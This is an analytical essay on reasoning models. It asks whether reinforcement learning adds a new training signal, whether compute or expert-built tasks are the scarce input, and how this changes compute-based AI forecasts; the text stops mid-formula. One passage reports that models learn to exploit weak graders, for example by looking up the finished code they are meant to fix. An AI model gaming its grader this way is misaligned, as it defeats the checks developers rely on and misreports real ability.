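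The first part of the forecast seems to have been roughly right. xAI's chart implied that the two stages were already equal for Grok 4 in July 2025, somewhat earlier than he expected. Genewein and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the later stages of training had begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. In Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026), a manager at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, says that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning by February 2026, compared with probably less than a quarter six months earlier. One supplier's share of work may not match the share of compute.

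It is harder to check whether growth then slowed to fourfold a year, because companies don't publish how much compute they use for each stage. If it did, Ord's slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute implies that reinforcement learning's yearly contribution to a score like AIME's would fall from 45 points, when compute was growing tenfold every four months, to 9.

Josh You thought progress in reasoning models might slow down at that stage, but he allowed that better data and algorithms could keep it fast. Reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index, but that figure comes from a single straight line fitted to the whole period, which could hide a modest slowdown. Ord's argument is also compatible with continued progress, since he expected future gains to come mostly from inference compute.

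## Does reinforcement learning supply a new training signal?

In pretraining, a model learns from existing text, whereas in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards it learns from whether its own attempts were right, information that doesn't exist until it makes them. This information passes the signal test only if it improves the model in a way that pretraining could not. Some researchers see it as a new source of knowledge, while others think it only brings out abilities the model already had from pretraining.

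### One training step

Suppose a textbook contains a problem and a worked solution of 200 tokens. Pretraining on that solution gives the model 200 corrections, each showing which token should have come next.

Reinforcement learning needs only the problem and a way to check the answer. The clearest large example is R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. Software gave an attempt 1 point if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. (DeepSeek also rewarded attempts for following the required layout, which this example ignores.) Training then compared the 16 attempts at each problem with one another:

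advantage = (score − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages and within limits on how much the model can change.

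A correct attempt may include a pointless detour, and training reinforces the detour too. Over many problems this effect should roughly cancel out, because detours also turn up in wrong attempts. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Reinforcement learning's new information is the result of checking reasoning that the model wrote. The answers are not a new kind of information, since a developer could add them to the pretraining text. A developer could also train on only the correct attempts as ordinary text, but selecting them would require the same checks.

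### What R1-Zero learned

Developers often train a model on worked examples before they begin reinforcement learning, which makes it hard to tell what each stage contributed. DeepSeek skipped the examples because it suspected that human solutions would limit the model, since people tend to leave out the checking and rethinking that led to their answers.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with majority voting. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Part of the gain came from the extra length. Scores jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens.

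DeepSeek then built R1 with additional stages, including worked examples and rewards based on human preferences.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general chat) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

Training R1-Zero on checked attempts at problems was enough to bring it to roughly the final model's level in mathematics and science. This training improved its general usefulness much less, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer.

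R1-Zero is an imperfect test because its base model had already been trained on a great deal of reasoning. The pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek thinks this text let the base model produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then sort. That is close to the view that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the base model already has.

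### The "Era of Experience"

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make the strongest claim for a new source of training signal in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They describe recent progress as an "era of human data", in which models learned from human writing and from expert examples and preferences. They predict that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from experience.

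In a lecture that NUS News reported in *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), Sutton called for a source of data that is experiential instead of static. A collection of human text stays the same however good the model becomes, while an agent that acts and observes the results produces new data as it improves, which can include things no person has tried.

AlphaZero is good evidence that this can work, since it learned from games against itself. But the rules of a board game let a computer generate and score any number of games. R1-Zero generated new attempts, but it learned from a fixed set of problems and correct answers and could not discover facts about the world, so it tests only part of Silver and Sutton's claim.

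### How much information is in a pass or a fail?

Ord estimated in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 provides at most about 16 bits of information. Most tokens are fairly predictable from the text before them, so Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, an attempt at a hard problem may run to 10,000 tokens and then provide at most 1 bit, for pass or fail. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. If the task takes a million tokens, it is about 3 million times less.

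R1-Zero made 512 attempts per step for 10,400 steps, so the accuracy checks provided at most 5.3 million bits. That is less than half the information in AlexNet's training labels. At Ord's rate, the base model's 14.8 trillion tokens would provide about 44 trillion bits, about 8 million times as much as the accuracy checks.

One bit per attempt is also a maximum. The average information in a pass/fail result depends on the pass rate p:

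H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 50%, the result is worth 1 bit. At 1% it is worth

0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 = 0.081 bits

or about a twelfth as much. A rare success is very informative, but nearly all the attempts are failures that anyone would have predicted. A result at a 99% pass rate is also worth only 0.081 bits.

If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 1%, training on a written solution with that answer provides 6.6 bits of information, and the amount grows as that probability falls. Written solutions are therefore most informative on problems the model can't yet solve, whereas reinforcement learning works best on problems it already solves about half the time. At a 1% pass rate, with R1-Zero's 16 attempts per problem, 85% of the groups would contain no success, and the model would learn nothing from them.

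Developers can get more from each attempt by choosing problems of suitable difficulty or by giving partial credit. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes five training runs on a 120-billion-parameter model. Three of them gave partial credit, with another model grading attempts against requirements that experts had written. The five runs used no worked examples and produced gains of 4.5 to 13.8 percentage points on twelve benchmarks. Mehta and Chen work for Surge AI, which supplies expert-built tasks.

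Ord suspects that the low information content will limit how broadly reinforcement learning improves a model. Mehta and Chen found mixed evidence for this. Training on questions about PDF documents also raised the score on AutomationBench, a test of office tasks, by 8.0 points. But the model trained on software engineering did not improve on SWE-bench Verified, another software engineering test.

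Ord also points out that some bits of information are worth more than others. Whether a proof works matters more to a mathematician than the wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. The signal test doesn't require a minimum amount of information, but the estimates show that reinforcement learning depends on pretraining to make success likely enough to learn from.

### Base models with many attempts

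Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the rival view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models' pass@k on mathematics, programming and image problems before and after reinforcement learning. The mathematics models had 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and most of them went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose to the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, the average score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

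A made-up case shows how both can happen. Out of 100 problems, a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 and no chance of solving the other 20. After training, it solves 60 of the 100 problems 70% of the time and never solves the other 40. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 4% to 42%. With 128 attempts per problem, however, the base model would solve almost all of its 80 problems, while the trained model would still solve only 60.

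Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. The probabilities were high, similar to those of the base model's own more typical answers. This suggests that training favoured solutions the base model could already produce, but the check covered only two AIME problems, with 16 answers to each.

Yue and colleagues found a different pattern with distillation, in which a small model learns from text a stronger model wrote. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions beat its base model at every k. So R1's solutions contained methods that the small model rarely or never found on its own. R1 might have learned them through reinforcement learning, or its much larger base model might already have had them. Yue and colleagues did not test R1's base model.

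### Sharpening without a check

Reinforcement learning could pass the signal test even if Yue and colleagues are right. If a base model can produce both good and bad solutions, and training makes the good ones more common, that training still requires information about which are good. Their view seriously threatens the test only if the same improvement is possible without checking any answers.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, found such a method. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and their method raises these probabilities to a power greater than one, which increases the advantage of likely answers over unlikely ones. If one solution is twice as likely as another, the fourth power makes it 16 times as likely. Calculating this for every possible answer is impossible, so their algorithm approximates it by repeatedly proposing changes to an answer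 and favouring those that make the whole answer more probable.

The method needed no training and no outside information about which answers were correct. With a single final answer, it matched and sometimes beat a leading reinforcement learning algorithm, but it used more inference compute. In those cases, the base model's own probabilities were about as good a guide as the correctness checks.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) cites other studies that support the same conclusion. In some, researchers trained models to be more certain of their own answers, or gave rewards unrelated to correctness, and got much of the usual gain. In another, training on a single problem produced most of the improvement that a full dataset did. These results are evidence that reinforcement learning does not supply a new training signal.

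None of these comparisons involved R1-Zero, though, and a method that relies on a model's confidence reinforces wrong answers when the model is confident in them. Checking the answers can correct this as long as the model sometimes produces the right one.

### Why very large values of k prove little

Any model that gives a correct solution some probability will eventually produce it, so with unlimited attempts every ordinary language model would solve every problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts is a realistic number. Even with that many attempts, a model can reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program choosing them at random would get a given problem right 12% of the time with 128 attempts and 64% of the time with 1,024.

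The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. On the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model did so for 23. On hard AIME problems, the base model did so in 5 of the 6 clear cases. These samples are small, but they suggest that lucky guesses don't explain the whole result. The programming results are more reliable because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

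At large k, pass@k also obscures improvement in a skill the model already has. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, so it completes the proof about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the success rate at each step to 97%, the model completes the proof 74% of the time. But given 1,024 attempts, the original model already has about a 63% chance of finding the proof at least once, and raising k further would erase most of the remaining difference. Someone who needs one reliable answer would reasonably say that the trained model can do something the original can't.

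### Prolonged training and Yang's twenty models

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would let a model solve problems that its base model cannot. In ProRL, a 2025 study that Yang cites, Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged training does expand the set of problems a model can solve. Yang's study, dated October 2026, included the second version of Liu and colleagues' model, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained for 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

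Yang compared 20 published models, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. Each model made eight attempts at every problem in sets of physics and mathematics questions, with a limit on the number of tokens. Yang then divided the change in average score into three parts:

- Finishing is the part that comes from reaching an answer before the tokens run out.
- Reliability is the part that comes from being right more often after finishing.
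- Reach is the part that comes from problems the starting model finished and got wrong all eight times, minus the same quantity with the two models swapped.

With limits of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. Sixteen of the models had trained with limits high enough for their starting models to finish nearly every attempt. At those limits, reliability contributed an average of 3.2 percentage points in physics, and finishing contributed 0.2. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets.

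Yang examined 121 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem at a limit of about 16,000 tokens, and 3 held up. The starting model solved 87 of the problems with 56 more attempts. Another 22 cases no longer qualified when Yang generated new attempts, and 9 differed only in the form of the answer. Two more cases held up in a smaller check with other limits. ProRL's second version accounted for two of the five cases that held up.

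On physics, that model's average score rose by 17.8 points at its training limit of about 8,000 tokens. All of the gain came from finishing more attempts, with the share completed rising from 45% to 99%. But reach may be understated here, because its definition excludes any problem on which the starting model left even one attempt unfinished. If those problems counted as unsolved, reach would be 6.7 points. So the study gives little support to the claim that prolonged training expands what a model can solve, but doesn't rule it out.

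Yang's study is less relevant to the signal test because of the models it started with. All of them could already produce long chains of thought, and most had learned to do so from R1's solutions, which came from earlier reinforcement learning. The study therefore shows what another round of reinforcement learning adds, but the signal test needs a comparison with a model that has had only pretraining. Eight attempts are also too few to establish that a model can't solve a problem.

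In a smaller experiment in the same study, reinforcement learning raised a model's solve rate on a problem only after the model had solved it at least once. Yang trained the 8-billion-parameter model repeatedly on 60 hard physics problems, and its solve rate on them rose from 10% to 28%, but its performance on 293 other hard problems didn't change. The run was about one-fiftieth as long as ProRL's, so a longer one might have transferred better to other problems.

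### What would settle the question?

Researchers would need separate evidence that reinforcement learning supplies a useful signal and that it produces a new ability. To test the signal, they could train copies of one base model on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 problems. One set of copies would get correct pass/fail results, a second would get the same number of passes assigned at random, and a third would train on the problems and answers as ordinary text. The base model itself would use Karan and Du's sampling method, with as much compute as the others. Reinforcement learning would meet the signal criterion if scores on new problems kept rising with the number of genuine results and none of the alternatives kept up.

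To show that reinforcement learning created a new ability, researchers would need problems that the base model fails in all of, say, 10,000 attempts, with someone checking the reasoning as well as the answers. No success in 10,000 attempts would put the true success rate below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. If reinforcement learning on other problems then raised that rate to 50%, "bringing out" an existing ability would be a poor description of the change. Starting with easy problems and moving on to harder ones might produce such a result, since a model that succeeds at one level has a better chance at the next. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this approach can take a model beyond its base. Chess models like those that Shen and colleagues trained would suit this test, because researchers know exactly which games the models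 saw in pretraining.

Reinforcement learning probably passes the signal test when compared with pretraining alone. R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME without further worked examples, and the methods that don't use checks have not matched that gain from the same base model. The main reason for doubt is the lack of a control with random rewards. The evidence that reinforcement learning creates new abilities is much weaker. The signal is new only to language models, because AlphaZero had already learned from wins and losses.

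Solving a previously unsolved problem doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning supplied a new training signal. If a frontier model in 2026 proves something that no mathematician had proved, it can't have copied the proof from its pretraining text. But it might have combined known steps in a new order, as people often do, and its base model might have done the same with enough attempts and a proof checker. Outsiders usually can't test this, because companies seldom release the base models behind their best systems. The proof would bear on the question if the company gave the base model the same tools and inference compute and the base model failed to find a proof.

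## Which input is scarce for reasoning models?

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards needs problems whose answers can be checked reliably, and compute to attempt them. Developers also need text and compute for pretraining, and more compute to serve users. Applying the scarcity test means finding which of these inputs would improve performance most for the next dollar, and whether reasoning training changed which input that is. Outsiders can't measure those returns directly, so they have to infer them from spending, prices and the substitutes that developers use.

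### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's hundredfold jumps in training compute between numbered GPT models ended in 2025. It released GPT-4.5 in February and GPT-5 in August, and GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

Before reasoning models, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. From around September 2024, tripling the compute for later training helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and it cost far less. Epoch AI illustrates this by supposing that GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training would have given the same overall performance. The tenfold saving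 is rough and probably comes from Ho and Berg's estimate, so it isn't an independent measurement.

OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not have enough time, compute for experiments or high-quality training problems, while Anthropic was beating it at coding.

Compute was certainly scarce. Josh You, quoted in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* on the AI news site Transformer, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Continuing the old trend would have required a run of 10^27 operations, which would probably have occupied half of those GPUs for three months. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that even GPT-4.5 had outgrown the company's largest cluster of chips. OpenAI also charged 10 to 15 times as much per token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, probably because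 a larger model takes more compute to serve.

Pretraining still seems to work. The newsletter post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* (tmychow) fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted, although a curve fitted to Meta's models may not apply to OpenAI's. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from training after pretraining. It adds that OpenAI had pretraining problems, which it has since fixed, and that these may have forced part of the shift to later training.

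A change in chip prices can't explain the shift, because pretraining and reinforcement learning use the same chips.

### One budget, divided twice

A made-up developer has $202 million to spend. Its model's score depends on P, the millions of dollars it spends on pretraining, and R, the millions it spends on reinforcement learning:

score = a × log₁₀ P + b × log₁₀ R

Another dollar adds an amount proportional to a/P if spent on pretraining, and to b/R if spent on reinforcement learning. The best split of the budget makes these equal, so P/R = a/b.

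Suppose a is 10 and b is 0.1 before reasoning training. The developer should then spend 100 times as much on pretraining as on the other input, or $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on the other. Reasoning training raises b to 10, so tripling either amount helps equally, as in Epoch AI's account. The developer should now spend $101 million on each.

| Division of the budget | Score before reasoning training | Score after |
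|---|---|---|
| $200 million pretraining, $2 million reinforcement learning | 23.0 | 26.0 |
| $101 million each | 20.2 | 40.1 |

The even split would have lost the developer almost 3 points before the change, but it gains 14 points afterwards. Starting from the old split, the next $1 million adds 0.02 points if spent on pretraining and 1.8 if spent on reinforcement learning.

The example treats reinforcement learning as a single purchase, but some of that money has to go on problems for the model to attempt.

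### How much human text is left?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate of the text supply in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024). They put the text on web pages that search engines index at about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that developers could use only 10% to 40% of it without hurting the model, but that training on the same text several times can help as much as having three to five times more text. These adjustments give an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

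The largest known datasets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a developer would need the whole stock of text in just under four years. Villalobos and colleagues give a median date of 2028 for this, with a range from 2026 to 2032. A training run that used all the text would take about 5 × 10^28 operations, 100 times Epoch AI's rough estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4.

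Developers often train a smaller model on more text than would be ideal for its training budget, because the result is cheaper to run. Overtraining in this way by a factor of five would bring the limit forward by a year, to about 6 × 10^27 operations. The move to reinforcement learning may instead make the limit arrive later than forecast, because a developer that uses its extra compute to have the model attempt problems needs less new text.

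Money buys very little additional text of this general kind. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would write 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Using private messages and closed social media might delay the limit by a year and a half, but it would gravely violate privacy. Repeating text and adding code are more practical, and each can compensate for losing up to 75% of the available text.

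Developers can therefore foresee the limit on human text, but it is less certain whether that limit already holds them back. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) states that limited data is already "somewhat reducing" the gains from larger pretraining runs, but gives no measurement. If tmychow's trend is right, the effect was small at the scale of GPT-4.5.

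### The market for tasks and expert data

Developers can have training tasks made to order, unlike general text. In January 2026, Barber and Denain published a study for Epoch AI's newsletter based on interviews with 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers. Suppliers sell environments, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program, together with tasks to perform in them. Each task has an instruction and a grader, usually automatic.

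Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, but a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while a good copy of a product like Slack can cost $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year starting September 2025.

More than 35 companies have emerged to meet the demand, according to Kourabi and Patel. Other companies recruit doctors, lawyers and financiers to design tasks and write solutions. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge AI, one of the largest, has revenue of close to $1 billion a year. But developers were already buying human-made data on this scale before reasoning models spread. Scale AI had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, and several AI companies mostly stopped using it after Meta absorbed most of the business. Some of the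 newer suppliers' revenue therefore replaces spending that used to go to Scale AI, rather than adding to the total.

The people Barber and Denain interviewed said that experts were fairly easy to find, but that managing them and checking their work was much harder. Models learn to exploit a weak grader, for instance by looking up the finished version of the code they are supposed to fix, so each task may need many rounds of repair. One founder said that only the difficulty of making enough good tasks limited the company's revenue.

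Bad tasks also waste compute. Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 of compute on each task during reinforcement learning. The company sells tasks, so it has an interest in making good ones look worth their price, but the figure is useful as a rough guide. In the budget example, if each task costs $1,000 and uses $2,400 of compute, the $101 million for reinforcement learning pays for about 29,700 tasks, with $30 million going to suppliers and $71 million to compute. Compute still takes 85% of the whole budget.

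The example also shows how a severe shortage would affect prices. If suppliers could deliver only 10,000 good tasks, the developer could usefully spend only $34 million on reinforcement learning. It would put the other $168 million into pretraining, and its score would fall by 2.5 points. One more task would then be worth almost five times what it cost, so the developer should be willing to pay about $14,000 for it. Actual prices are mostly below $2,000, which suggests that developers aren't that short of the kinds of task they can buy, but prices can't show a shortage of tasks that nobody yet knows how to make or grade.

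### How companies divide their compute

The final training run takes a small part of a developer's research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated its share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. For two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, it was 12.3% and 22.6% over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even though it released a model with a smaller training run that year.

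Serving users and doing research compete for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between the two, with a larger share going to research in 2024. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, around three times its 2025 budget. Barber and Denain cite a projection that $19 billion will go to research, which would leave about 60% for serving users and other uses.

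Anthropic has moved the other way. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* analysed the accounts the company published in October 2026 before selling shares. Epoch AI had earlier relied on press reports for its analysis of all of 2025.

| Company and period | Compute spending | Share for serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $17 billion | About half |
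| OpenAI, 2026 (planned) | About $50 billion | Up to about 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | At most 44% |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | About $6.8 billion | About 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | At most 27% |

The two companies' budgets show both buying compute as fast as they can, but don't support a general shift from training to inference, or the reverse. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a November 2026 finding that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic wrote in its filing that "customer demand exceeds available compute". In the first half of 2026, it earned almost $7 for every dollar it spent on serving customers, yet it used at least two-thirds of its compute for training, research and its own staff. That may mean Anthropic valued research even more than those sales. It had also reserved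 much of the capacity 12 to 18 months earlier, before it could know how many customers it would have.

The wider market is short of compute too. Each token has become much cheaper to produce, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that usage is growing faster than costs are falling, so total spending keeps rising. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for tokens is outpacing supply. Epoch AI estimates that the top five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the leading developers can still get more by outbidding others.

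Spending on tasks is small compared with spending on compute. If Anthropic spent $1 billion a year on environments, half a year's worth would cost about a twelfth of the at least $5.9 billion it spent on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. But this doesn't prove that tasks are plentiful, because a developer that can't find good ones will also spend little on them.

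### The case that data is the limit

Barber and Denain give the simplest argument that data is the scarce input. They argue that without varied, high-quality tasks, a developer that adds reinforcement learning compute risks wasting much of it. Forethought extends this argument to work that is hard to grade. It separates three kinds of shortage: too little data of a kind developers already have, data whose quality is too low, and no data on some skill. Developers have plenty of code, for example, but few records of someone deciding which research idea to pursue.

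Forethought thinks that skills learned through reinforcement learning still carry over poorly to other tasks. If that continues, developers who want to automate AI research may have to build training data for most parts of the job, perhaps by recording researchers' screens. Forethought accepts that this could cause a significant delay.

Its more optimistic conclusion is about a later period, when AI systems do most AI research and improve their own software quickly. Forethought argues that this software progress doesn't require ever larger datasets, because it means getting the same abilities from less compute and less data. Two problems would still slow progress. Today's data mostly captures what human experts already know, so AI systems would have to create better examples from scratch to go beyond that level. New techniques would also arrive without the millions of posts and programs from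 which models learned about the transformer, a problem Forethought calls a "paradigm tax".

Forethought expects data problems to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each is still faster than the last. But if good data became harder to make at every step, the slowdown would grow, and later improvements could stop getting faster. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of this period, but that is a judgement about systems nobody has built.

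Forethought is more worried about compute. If some algorithms work better only in larger training runs, software progress might be half as fast when compute stops growing, which could very plausibly prevent acceleration.

### Can compute make its own data?

The opposing argument is that developers can turn compute into most kinds of data. A model can attempt a problem thousands of times, grade other models' answers and write new text. If this works well enough, compute is the scarce input, because developers could use more of it to produce the data they lack.

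The best evidence comes from programming. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that started with 450,000 changes that people had proposed to public software. A language model worked out how to install each program, and the software's own tests checked that the change fixed something without breaking anything else. After filtering, 21,336 tasks remained, about 5% of the original. Another project, SWE-smith, has a model add bugs to working programs and keeps the bugs that make at least one test fail. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to train its V3.2 model.

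These methods depend on software and tests that people wrote. Kourabi and Patel believe buyers have acquired failed startups to get their private code. Where nobody has written the equivalent of a test, the results are worse. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many suppliers used AI tools to copy websites, and that the copies were too buggy to be useful. Models can also write grading rules, but in early 2026 AI companies still mostly bought rules that people had written.

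Synthetic text has similar limits. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But Villalobos and colleagues cite studies in which models trained repeatedly on their own output produced increasingly uniform and unrealistic text. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. Synthetic data has worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can detect and reject mistakes.

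### Compute is still scarce, with a different best use

Compared with the chat models of 2024, reasoning models fail the scarcity test in mathematics and programming. Compute was scarce before and still is. Its best use moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and developers can use more compute to produce more problems for that training. Someone who counts pretraining compute and reinforcement learning compute as separate inputs could say the models pass, but only for the period when companies used very little compute for reinforcement learning. By the time xAI divided Grok 4's training compute about equally between the two, most of the difference in returns had probably disappeared.

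The result is less certain for office work, scientific research and other fields where answers are hard to check. Good tasks may already be the scarce input there, since extra compute can't easily replace the people who design and grade them. The case for this would be stronger if ordinary tasks came to cost much more than the compute used on each one. It would also be stronger if developers left chips idle while waiting for tasks, but in 2026 they were still short of chips.

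## What does the verdict change in a forecast based on training compute?

A forecast based on training compute estimates how much compute a capability needs and when a developer will be able to afford it. The forecaster can treat reasoning models as part of the existing trend, as a one-off gain or as a second input. The choice changes the predicted date, and treating them as a second input also changes what the forecaster has to measure.

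### Two curves that meet

The best-known forecast based on training compute is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. She used several comparisons with biology, including the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood and the computation of all nervous systems over the course of evolution. Her central estimates ranged from about 10^28 to 10^41 operations, and she combined them into one weighted distribution.

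She then projected how fast developers would close the gap. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the required compute every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. *Biological Anchors*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the result as two curves, in which the cost of the system falls while the amount someone will pay for it rises. The forecast date is when the curves cross. Cotra's median was about 2050.

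If everything grows steadily, the waiting time is

years = log(required / affordable) / log(g × s)

where g is the yearly growth in affordable compute and s is the factor by which algorithms cut the requirement each year. The product g × s is the growth in effective compute.

Errors in that product can move the date a long way. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports John Crox's comparison of later measurements with the growth expected by Cotra and a 2023 update by Tom Davidson. They had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which they had assumed would raise efficiency by 30% a year but which raised it by about 200%. Using the measured rates moved the date from Davidson's model from 2043 to 2030. Better values for the multipliers were enough to make that correction without a paradigm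 break.

### One set of inputs, three ways to enter reasoning models

Suppose that at the start of 2025 some capability requires 10^31 operations with the methods in use before reasoning models, and that the largest affordable training run is 10^26 operations. Affordable compute grows fourfold a year, and algorithmic progress halves the requirement every eight months, a factor of 2.83 a year. Effective compute therefore grows 11.3-fold a year. The growth rates are close to published ones, but the other inputs are invented.

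**(a) Part of the trend.** Reasoning training is one of the many improvements that keep the compute requirement falling at its usual rate, so the forecast doesn't change. Closing the 100,000-fold gap takes 5 / 1.054 = 4.7 years, and the capability arrives in September 2029.

**(b) A one-off gain.** Reasoning training cuts the requirement tenfold, Ho and Berg's central estimate, and the old trend continues from there. At a halving time of eight months, a tenfold cut equals

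log₂(10) × 8 = 3.32 × 8 ≈ 27 months

of ordinary algorithmic progress. But the date moves forward by only 11 months, to October 2028. Affordable compute is growing too, and the two trends together would have closed a tenfold gap in 11 months anyway. At the slower growth that Cotra and Davidson expected, the same gain would have been worth 22 months.

**(c) A second input.** A developer can now reach the capability with less training compute by using more inference compute on each task. Suppose that a 30-fold increase in inference compute replaces a tenfold increase in training compute (the range found for games, programming and science questions is 14-fold to 40-fold), and that the inference compute people will pay for on one task grows tenfold a year. Each year's growth in inference compute then has the same effect as a 4.75-fold increase in training compute, as long as inference can keep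 replacing training at that rate.

| How reasoning models enter | Waiting time | Date |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Part of the trend | 4.7 years | September 2029 |
| (b) One-off tenfold gain | 3.8 years | October 2028 |
| (c) Second input, useful up to 30 times the original inference | 3.8 years | October 2028 |
| (c) Second input, useful up to 100 times | 3.5 years | June 2028 |
| (c) Second input, no limit reached | 2.9 years | November 2027 |

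If the second input stops helping early, (c) gives the same date as (b). If it keeps helping, the capability arrives almost two years earlier than under (a), but at first each task takes nearly 800 times as much inference compute. Anyone who is willing to use only the original amount, or whose task doesn't benefit from longer thinking, still has to wait until September 2029. A date under (c) therefore means little unless the forecast also states how much inference compute each task may use.

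Cotra's framework has no place for such a budget. Her formula for the requirement is

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

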